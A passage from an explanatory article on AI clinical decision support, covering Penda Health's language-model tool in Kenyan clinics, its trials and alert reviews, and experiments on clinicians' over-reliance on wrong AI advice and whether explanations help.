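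*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that a similar system, MedAware, raised almost 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, and that these were five times more clinically relevant. If that means the share of relevant alerts was five times as high, doctors saw only about a twentieth as many relevant alerts. For example, if the old rules raised 10,000 alerts, 10% of them relevant, and MedAware raised 100, 50% of them relevant, the number of relevant alerts would fall from 1,000 to 50. In a separate study in Boston, the existing system would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, so it may be safer to use such a system alongside a short list of high-risk rules than to replace all the rules with it.

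Reviewers in Boston also judged 79.7% of a sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid, but reviewing alerts cannot reveal errors that no longer trigger them. A hospital could look for those errors by letting a retired rule run silently and following up the patients it would have flagged. Unlike a timer that suppresses deterioration alerts for a few hours, a retired rule stays off until somebody notices that it is needed.

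## A language model that checks clinic notes in Kenya

Drug-order rules compare a prescription with a few fields in the patient's record. A large language model, a program that learns to read and write from huge amounts of text, can check the clinician's whole note, including whether the symptoms and test results support the prescription. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a tool based on such a model, AI Consult, since February 2024 to check for mistakes while the patient is still at the clinic.

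Patients at Penda mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years, complete a one-year supervised internship and then treat people of all ages for almost any complaint. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's earlier system, a set of decision trees for some common conditions. Within a year, alongside other quality work, adherence to guidelines rose from the national level of 40% to over 90%. But the trees could not cover the variety of cases a clinical officer sees in a day.

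### From a button to a background check

In the first version of AI Consult, the clinician clicked a button, chose which part of the visit to check and received written feedback. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 responses, gave 85 one of the top two ratings out of five and judged none harmful. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a review of visits from that period, reports that clinicians fully removed the risk in their first notes in only 8% of visits and took up harmful and beneficial advice unevenly.

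A tool that waits for a request also misses the errors that matter most, because a clinician who has not noticed a mistake has no reason to ask about it. The second version, introduced in January 2025, therefore checks every visit in the background. It runs at five points: the vital signs and main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests ordered, the diagnosis and the treatment. Each check returns one of three colours:

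- **Green.** A tick appears, and the clinician carries on.
- **Yellow.** A bell appears for a moderate concern, and the clinician can open the message or ignore it.
- **Red.** A pop-up appears for a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can leave the plan as it is, so the alert is not a hard stop.

Penda's first design had only the red pop-ups. The team added yellow because many useful corrections did not justify an interruption, and green because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. The green tick also confirms that the check has run, a kind of confirmation FirstEnergy's grid operators did not have in 2003.

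### When the check runs

Penda first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. A check that runs too early flags the absence of things the clinician was about to write. Penda settled on running the check when the clinician finishes typing in a field and moves to another.

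This rule caused an unexpected loop in testing:

1. The clinician finished the vital signs and began typing the clinical notes.
2. A red alert about the vital signs appeared.
3. The clinician acknowledged it, and the software treated this as leaving the notes field.
4. The model checked the half-written notes, found them incomplete and raised another red alert.

Engineers fixed the loop by changing the software so that acknowledgements no longer triggered a check. Each alert was reasonable given the text the model had received, so reviewing only the model's answers might not have revealed the fault.

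The tool also had to be fast, because a slower model might give better advice but deliver it after the clinician had moved on. Penda used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, partly for its speed. When many clinicians began using the tool at once, the answers slowed down, and Penda had to rewrite the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

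### Thresholds written in words

AI Consult's alert threshold is in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each note. There is no risk score that Penda can raise or lower. The prompt defines the three colours and gives examples of each. In one red example, a four-year-old has a severe headache and a temperature of 39°C, but the notes do not mention a check for signs of meningitis. In a yellow example, a woman has lower abdominal pain and the notes leave out her menstrual history.

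Penda adjusts the alert threshold by rewriting the model's prompt. Early versions produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda added an instruction not to use red for side issues, such as a missing sexual history when the patient has a mild sore throat. The prompt also includes local knowledge, for example that Zefcolin is a cough syrup and not an antibiotic.

Clinicians can read and correct such a threshold without retraining a model, but they cannot calculate the right threshold by weighing the harm of a miss against that of a false alert. Written rules can also contradict each other. In the published prompt for vital signs, the list of thresholds assigns yellow to a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate or oxygen level, but a later rule makes this omission red.

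Penda can still check whether the colours correspond to clinical errors. Korom and colleagues asked physicians to rate a sample of visits from the notes and compared the ratings with the colour of each visit's last check. The table shows the share of visits in which the physicians found a clinically meaningful error.

| Part of the visit | Last check red | Last check yellow | Last check green |
|---|---|---|---|
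| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours distinguish better care from worse in three of the four rows. They carry no information for tests, so a red alert about tests interrupts the clinician for little reason. A green tick is also weak reassurance, since the physicians found an error in a third of the treatment plans marked green. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so all of these figures are imprecise.

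### One visit, from note to changed prescription

A mother brought in a 17-month-old child who weighed 11.5 kg. The child had been vomiting the day before and now had diarrhoea, but no fever or signs of dehydration. A stool test found mucus but no blood or parasites. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and a five-day course of metronidazole, a drug that treats some bacterial and parasitic infections.

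The check on the treatment plan came back red. According to the alert, metronidazole is not indicated for uncomplicated gastroenteritis when the test has found no parasite, and the clinician should stop it, continue the salts and zinc, and teach the mother the signs of dehydration. The clinician removed the metronidazole. The final plan also included instructions for the mother to keep breastfeeding and to give 115 ml of rehydration fluid after each loose stool. That amount matches the guideline in the prompt, which is 10 ml per kilogram.

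The alert was useful because it gave a reason that the clinician could check against the stool result a few lines higher in the same record. If the clinician had suspected that the test had missed a parasite, they could have kept the prescription with one click.

### What the 2025 study found

Penda and OpenAI ran the first large study of this version. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, helped with the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the rest, the software only recorded the alerts it would have shown. The reported total is 39,849 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

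The 108 physicians rated 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The study treats the first month as a settling-in period and bases its main results on the seven weeks after it.

| Reduction in errors with the tool | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

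Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. By these figures, the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool, compared with about 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with about 57%.

Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it. The study did not show that the tool made patients feel better. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about four in ten patients answered.

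### What changed when managers encouraged its use

In the first month, the tool's effects on diagnosis and treatment were too small to distinguish from zero. Managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was still red. At the start, it was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts were correcting little more than those who did not.

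From March, Penda appointed experienced users at each clinic to coach their colleagues, discussed real cases in training sessions and told each clinician how their "left in red" rate compared with everyone else's. Many were surprised by the comparison. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

The managers' coaching may not explain the whole improvement, because the software also got better. During the first month, Penda was still speeding up the answers and revising the prompts, and red alerts did not appear reliably. An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after a visit in that period. The model had raised several red alerts advising oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them. To measure the effect of coaching separately from that of better software, Penda would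 have had to coach only some of the clinicians.

The "left in red" rate is also a risky target. A clinician can turn an alert green by improving the care or by adding a sentence to the notes, and the physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. The physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. When Korom and colleagues had language models rate the visits, GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer. The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1 may have found a larger reduction because a language model had also checked the notes during the visit.

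The fall in first-draft red alerts is more encouraging. At the start, 45% of visits with the tool had a red result the first time the model checked some part of the notes. By the end this had fallen to 35%, while the other group's rate stayed between 45% and 50%. The same model checked both groups, so a change in the prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. Clinicians were apparently avoiding mistakes before the tool pointed them out, which is the opposite of the deskilling that Bainbridge feared.

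The clinicians may have partly learned to write notes that the model accepts. The fall also appeared in first checks of treatment, which is harder to explain by fuller notes alone. But the study lasted only 11 weeks, and nobody removed the tool afterwards to see whether the improvement lasted.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a trial of whether the tool helped patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and advice during the tool's development but had no role in the trial. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

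The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore did not show a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range at 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

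The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Unlike in the 2025 study, visits took about the same time in both groups, with a median of 11 minutes. The model cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

Better plans may well not change the main outcome, because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. The child with diarrhoea would probably have recovered with or without metronidazole. Suppose the tool prevents seven treatment errors per 100 visits, as in the 2025 study, and one such error in 50 leads to a treatment failure. It would prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients, but the trial was too small to detect a fall of less than about 10 per 1,000. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair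 of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes one of the trial's authors, who estimates that a conclusive trial would need about 139,000 people.

Two features of the trial may also have reduced the measured effect. Penda added no incentives to use the tool, although the 2025 study had found little benefit before managers began encouraging clinicians to use it. The trial started four days after that study ended, in the same clinics. If Penda randomly assigned clinicians to new groups, about half of those without the tool had recently used it, and anything they had learned from it would reduce the difference between the groups.

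### How the adjusted result can point the other way

The unadjusted odds ratio is 1.08, which slightly favours working without the tool, while the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours using it. This can happen when one group has a larger share of its patients at clinics where treatment often fails. The following example uses two invented clinics.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
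|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 100 (1%) | 12 of 600 (2%) |
| Both clinics | 41 of 1,100 (3.7%) | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |

Patients do better with the tool at each clinic, but the tool group's combined failure rate is higher because most of its patients went to clinic A, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The trial had imbalances this large. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, whereas Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. Because the trial randomised clinicians, not patients, a few busy clinicians could make the two groups at a clinic very unequal in size. They could also distort the raw failure rates if their patients had unusually many failures. The adjusted analysis gives such clusters less weight. Agweyu and colleagues do not report failure rates by clinic, so this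 explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

The adjusted ratio was the trial's main analysis and is the fairer comparison, but it depends on a statistical model and fewer than 200 failures. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. These estimates are not independent, because the model pulls each one towards the average.

News reports could mislead in either direction. Michigan Public describes a "23% decrease in treatment failures", but that figure refers to the adjusted odds, and slightly more patients in the tool group had a treatment failure. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw rates, which do not show that the trial's best estimate favours the tool.

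### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, or 92% in total. They rated it as neutral in 40 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. They then judged whether the clinician's response to the advice was justified.

| Clinician followed the advice | Alerts | Response justified | Response not justified |
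|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 195 (19.5%) | 180 | 15 |
| Partly | 573 (57.3%) | 86 | 487 |
| Not at all | 232 (23.2%) | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 (28.4%) | 716 (71.6%) |

Clinicians rejected fewer than a quarter of these alerts outright, compared with about 80% of drug interaction warnings, but the reviewers considered only 18 of the 232 rejections justified. Partial responses accounted for most of the unjustified decisions (487 of 716). For example, a clinician might stop an unnecessary drug but not arrange the follow-up that the same alert recommended. A hospital that counted only dismissed alerts would miss these partial responses.

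Clinicians are more likely to follow an alert only in part when it combines several steps, so Penda could list the steps separately and let clinicians mark each one as done or rejected. Pressure from patients may also affect how clinicians respond. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A clinician who follows good advice to withhold a drug may therefore lose the patient to another provider.

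The reviewers may have been too harsh in some cases, because they judged the response from the records. One clinician in the 2025 survey complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything. The 92% is also not a positive predictive value, because advice can be safe and appropriate even if the original plan was acceptable.

If Penda has 1,000 visits a day, and 35% of them produce a red alert, and 4.2% of those alerts are unsafe or inappropriate, then clinicians see about 15 such alerts a day. The review does not show how often clinicians followed these alerts, so it does not measure automation bias.

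The yellow tier has a different weakness, which is that clinicians are free to ignore its alerts even when they are important. Michigan Public describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert flagged the boy's fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. Njeri heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

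### When physicians see the same patients

Both Kenyan studies measured the quality of care from written notes. If a clinician never asked about a symptom, neither the model nor the reviewer could detect it from the notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, avoided this problem by having a physician also examine each patient.

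A community health worker saw the patient and wrote a plan, then received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. A physician then saw the patient independently and provided the treatment. Afterwards, the physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which came after the feedback. The researchers also offered patients tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. The study included 660 patients, but a software error left usable physician ratings for only about 450.

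The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. On-site physicians saw almost no improvement, but academic physicians who read the notes of 59 patients saw a large one.

| Plans with an error | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | 64% | 63% |
| On-site physicians, 59 selected patients | 93% | 90% |
| Academic physicians, the same 59 patients | 63% | 48% |

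The laboratory results were closer to the on-site physicians' view. After the feedback, health workers added 27 anaemia tests and 15 tests for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money, and one that would have been positive. The language model had advised confirming malaria with a positive test before starting this patient's treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

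Health workers did little to filter the model's advice. The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and health workers followed 37% of them. Another 35% would have moved the plan further away, and health workers followed 34% of those. Abaluck and colleagues also gave the model the physician's own record of the symptoms and examination, but this helped only slightly. The model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

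The on-site physicians were not necessarily right. They missed most cases of anaemia, and much of their disagreement with the academic physicians was about patients with high blood pressure. The academics may have given more weight to long-term risks, or the on-site physicians may have known from talking to a patient that more aggressive treatment would not work.

The Nigerian results do not apply directly to Penda. The health workers had a narrower role than clinical officers, and their plans had no effect on the patient's treatment, which may have made the workers less careful. They also received several suggestions for every patient, while Penda's reviewers looked only at red alerts. Still, the contrast between the two groups of physicians is a good reason to doubt that the 13% fall in treatment errors at Penda reflects an equal improvement in care. Penda could check this by having a physician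 examine a random sample of patients in both groups straight after the clinical officer does, before either sees the other's notes.

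## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice, with and without explanations

Experiments can measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice, which the review of Penda's red alerts did not do. Researchers show clinicians cases with known answers and attach advice to each one, some of it deliberately wrong. If clinicians do worse on the cases with wrong advice, the drop measures over-reliance.

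The measured drop in accuracy from wrong advice depends on the comparison. Suppose doctors get 60% of cases right working alone, 80% with correct advice and 20% with wrong advice. Their accuracy with wrong advice is 60 percentage points lower than with correct advice, but only 40 points lower than with no advice. The other 20 points are the benefit of correct advice. Only an experiment that includes unaided cases can separate that benefit from the harm of wrong advice.

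Many of these experiments also test explanations, in the hope that a doctor who sees a bad reason will reject the advice. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. A feature list shows how much each reading contributed to a recommendation. Some systems show similar past cases with known diagnoses, and language models can generate written explanations. Researchers can also falsify the explanation separately from the advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a test in which clinicians saw a model's recommended insulin dose next to a feature list the researchers had scrambled.

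### Radiologists and a made-up AI system

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Mammograms rated correctly | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
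|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the 12 misleading cases wrong. The radiologists never read cases without suggestions, so if correct suggestions raised the scores in the first column, the table overstates the harm from wrong ones.

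A smaller experiment on brain scans did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as normal without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. Each percentage is based on just 30 readings, so the result for the very experienced readers is encouraging but far from certain.

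The source of advice may matter less than its content. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by people but labelled some of it as an AI's. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate under either label. A confident colleague can evidently mislead a doctor too, as the leak analysts misled the pipeline operators at Marshall.

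### Heatmaps that revealed the error

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations could repair this harm. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the US. Each judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's acute respiratory failure. The clinicians assessed two cases without AI and then six with it, three with a sound model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of them also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays as explanations.

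The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model biased to predict pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs, which should have made the bias visible. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

| Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | No explanation | With heatmap |
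|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and even this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). At the top of that range, they would have recovered almost two-thirds of the loss, so the experiment does not prove that heatmaps are useless. But this was an easy test for heatmaps, because they pointed to the wrong part of the body.

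Heatmaps also add little when the advice is mostly good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

### How far advice pulls an estimate

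Wrong advice can also shift a judgement without replacing it. This is called anchoring, and it is easiest to measure when the answer is a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. Half of the images had a time limit. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest, so the researchers did not need to add errors.

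One way to express the pull of the advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. A pathologist estimates 22% alone, then sees an AI estimate of 35% and settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved 8 of the 13 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is about 0.6, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. The shift matters because some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells. Based on the 30% estimate, the laboratory would run a test that could miss a mutation because the sample contains too little tumour DNA.

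Rosbach and colleagues found that such reversals, in which a correct first judgement became wrong after wrong advice, made up 7% of all assisted estimates. That share is small next to the mammography results, but its denominator includes estimates where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Suppose that in 100 estimates the AI is wrong 20 times, and the pathologist alone would have been right in 14 of those 20. Seven reversals would then mean that wrong advice misled the pathologist in half the cases where it could have.

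The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and more under time pressure. Time pressure made the errors from reversals larger but did not make reversals more common. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

Moving halfway towards an adviser's estimate is often sensible, though, because the average of two independent, equally good estimates is usually better than either. The experts' overall accuracy did improve with the AI. Their greater reliance on the AI when short of time is a stronger sign of a problem, because a time limit does not make the AI more accurate. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency.

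### Trained doctors and a chatbot's mistakes

Teaching doctors about AI does not reliably protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

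Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors did not affect the three cases with sound recommendations, they lowered scores on the three with flawed recommendations by about 28 points on average. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone. The training may still have helped, since untrained doctors might have done worse.

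### Trials in which explanations helped

The best recent result in favor of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

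| | Diagnosis only | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first answer correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Gave the model's answer when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

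Only the gain from step-by-step reasons was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists catch the model's errors. The last row supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis followed wrong answers about as rarely as those who saw the reasons. The main difference was that the advice given with reasons was better, and radiologists followed it more often.

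The advantage of step-by-step reasons remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It disappeared when they included only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats, but this also excluded the cases where the format could matter most. The model made four errors in the step-by-step format, which is a small sample to judge by. The model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists.

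The ranked list did surprisingly badly. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors may see five named diagnoses as a complete set and stop thinking of others. Other tools that offer a choice of options could have the same problem, although an evaluative AI would also give the evidence against each one.

### Following more of everything

An explanation can raise the average score even if it makes people worse at catching errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a plain recommendation with versions that broke the advice down by type of data, explained it in words, or did both. The AI was right in 75% of trials.

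| | Plain recommendation | Breakdown and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Responded appropriately overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the bottom row is

*a* × (share of correct advice followed) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong advice overridden).

If the AI had been right only 40% of the time, the same behaviour would have given 53.4% for the plain version and 52.2% for the rich one. The richer display made people agree with the AI more, which looked better because the AI was usually right. If a hospital keeps a doctor in charge to catch the AI's mistakes, the middle row matters most, and it was worse with the richer display.

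Citations had a similar but stronger effect in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). With a language model's help, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34% of the time if it had no supporting citation and 77% if it had one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted 92% of the uncited answers but only 35% of the cited ones. The cited answers may have differed in other ways, such as sounding more certain, so the citations may not explain the whole gap.

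### Why explanations fail

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's diagnosis, but not whether the diagnosis is correct. A cloudy patch on an X-ray could be pneumonia or fluid from heart failure, and a heatmap over the patch fits both. A doctor who sees the correct region highlighted may take that as confirmation of the model's diagnosis. Even an obviously misplaced heatmap helps only if the doctor knows what the colours mean and stops to think about them.

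Explanations also take time to check. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the step-by-step output averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. At that length, a radiologist who read 100 scans a day would have to read almost 19,000 words of output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations are supposed to prevent this reliance, but a long one could increase it by making the output harder to check.

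Some evidence suggests that doctors do not weigh an AI's reasoning closely. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 91% of the time when the step-by-step reasoning was sound and 94% of the time when it contained an error. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians saw a model's answer first and then its reasoning. When the answer was biased, seeing the reasoning did not reduce the harm.

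Advice can also make doctors more confident without giving them a reason to be. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for revising their reading of a mammogram after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence and not the rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed the rating, they gave that reason about as often as they said the AI had pointed out something they had missed. The second reason at least suggests they looked at the image again.

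### Explanations a clinician can check

Defenders of explanations reply that most of these displays justify an answer without giving the doctor an easy way to test it. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried a display designed to help users test the AI's answer. Fifty-six medical students and doctors judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong on 6 of 24 X-rays. Half the participants could open a card that told them where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card gave no diagnosis or confidence score, so participants had to look at the X-ray again to use it.

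When the advice was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 without it. They also spent 5.1 seconds looking at the X-ray instead of 4.3, and accepted the wrong advice without any recorded check in 31.0% of cases instead of 37.5%.

Their decisions improved much less. They rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice with the card and 51.2% without it, a difference of about nine rejections in 168 chances. Han and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of better diagnosis. Random guessing in a yes-or-no task would reject half of the wrong advice. The card got people to look again, but that only helps if they can recognise what the X-ray shows.

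Penda's metronidazole alert was easier to check because it cited a stool result that a clinician could hardly misread. Explanations that cite a plain fact are probably the most useful, but many diagnoses do not depend on such a fact.

### Making the clinician answer first

*Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts the remedies for over-reliance into two groups. The first group makes users consider the evidence themselves, and the second helps them understand how reliable the system is. The simplest remedy in the first group is to hide the advice until clinicians have recorded their own answer.

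*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Letting them form a view first can lead to more appropriate use and more accurate decisions. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones hardly helped. The two findings are compatible because a doctor who has already decided is harder to sway, and so more likely to reject correct advice as well as wrong advice.

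In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians used a customised version of GPT either before or after giving their own opinion. Scores were 9.9 points higher than with conventional resources when clinicians used the AI first, and 6.8 points higher when they gave their own opinion first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. These are overall scores, so they do not show whether clinicians who answered first were better at rejecting wrong advice.

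Physicians who answer before seeing the AI's advice can stick with a wrong answer even when the AI is right. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), 231 emergency physicians in Turkey looked for a collapsed lung on X-rays, then saw the AI's marking. In subtle cases, they wrongly answered "no" 339 times before seeing it. After the AI flagged the problem, they ordered a CT scan in 211 of these cases (62%), so more than a third of the misses remained despite a correct alert. The AI was correct in every case, so the study doesn't measure how much answering first protects physicians from wrong advice. About 30% of the physicians' paired answers were inconsistent with each other, perhaps because the questions were confusing.

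Answering first also means the clinician does the whole task every time, which keeps the skill in use but loses most of the time the AI might have saved.

### Showing when the advice is doubtful

Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, according to the radiology society RSNA. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a related idea on 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

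This is the clearest success among the remedies, because the trial included wrong advice and measured the quality of the doctors' reasoning. A rough comparison suggests that the cues might recover about half of the 14 points that doctors lost in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models and doctors.

The traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families, so it worked as a second opinion rather than just a display of the model's own doubt. Other models may easily notice an error that a researcher has inserted into otherwise sound advice, but they are less likely to notice one they would have made themselves, for instance because they all learned from the same outdated guideline. The light would then be green, and the doctor would have even less reason to check. A trial that used the model's natural mistakes would show how serious this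 problem is.

### Do the results apply to real work?

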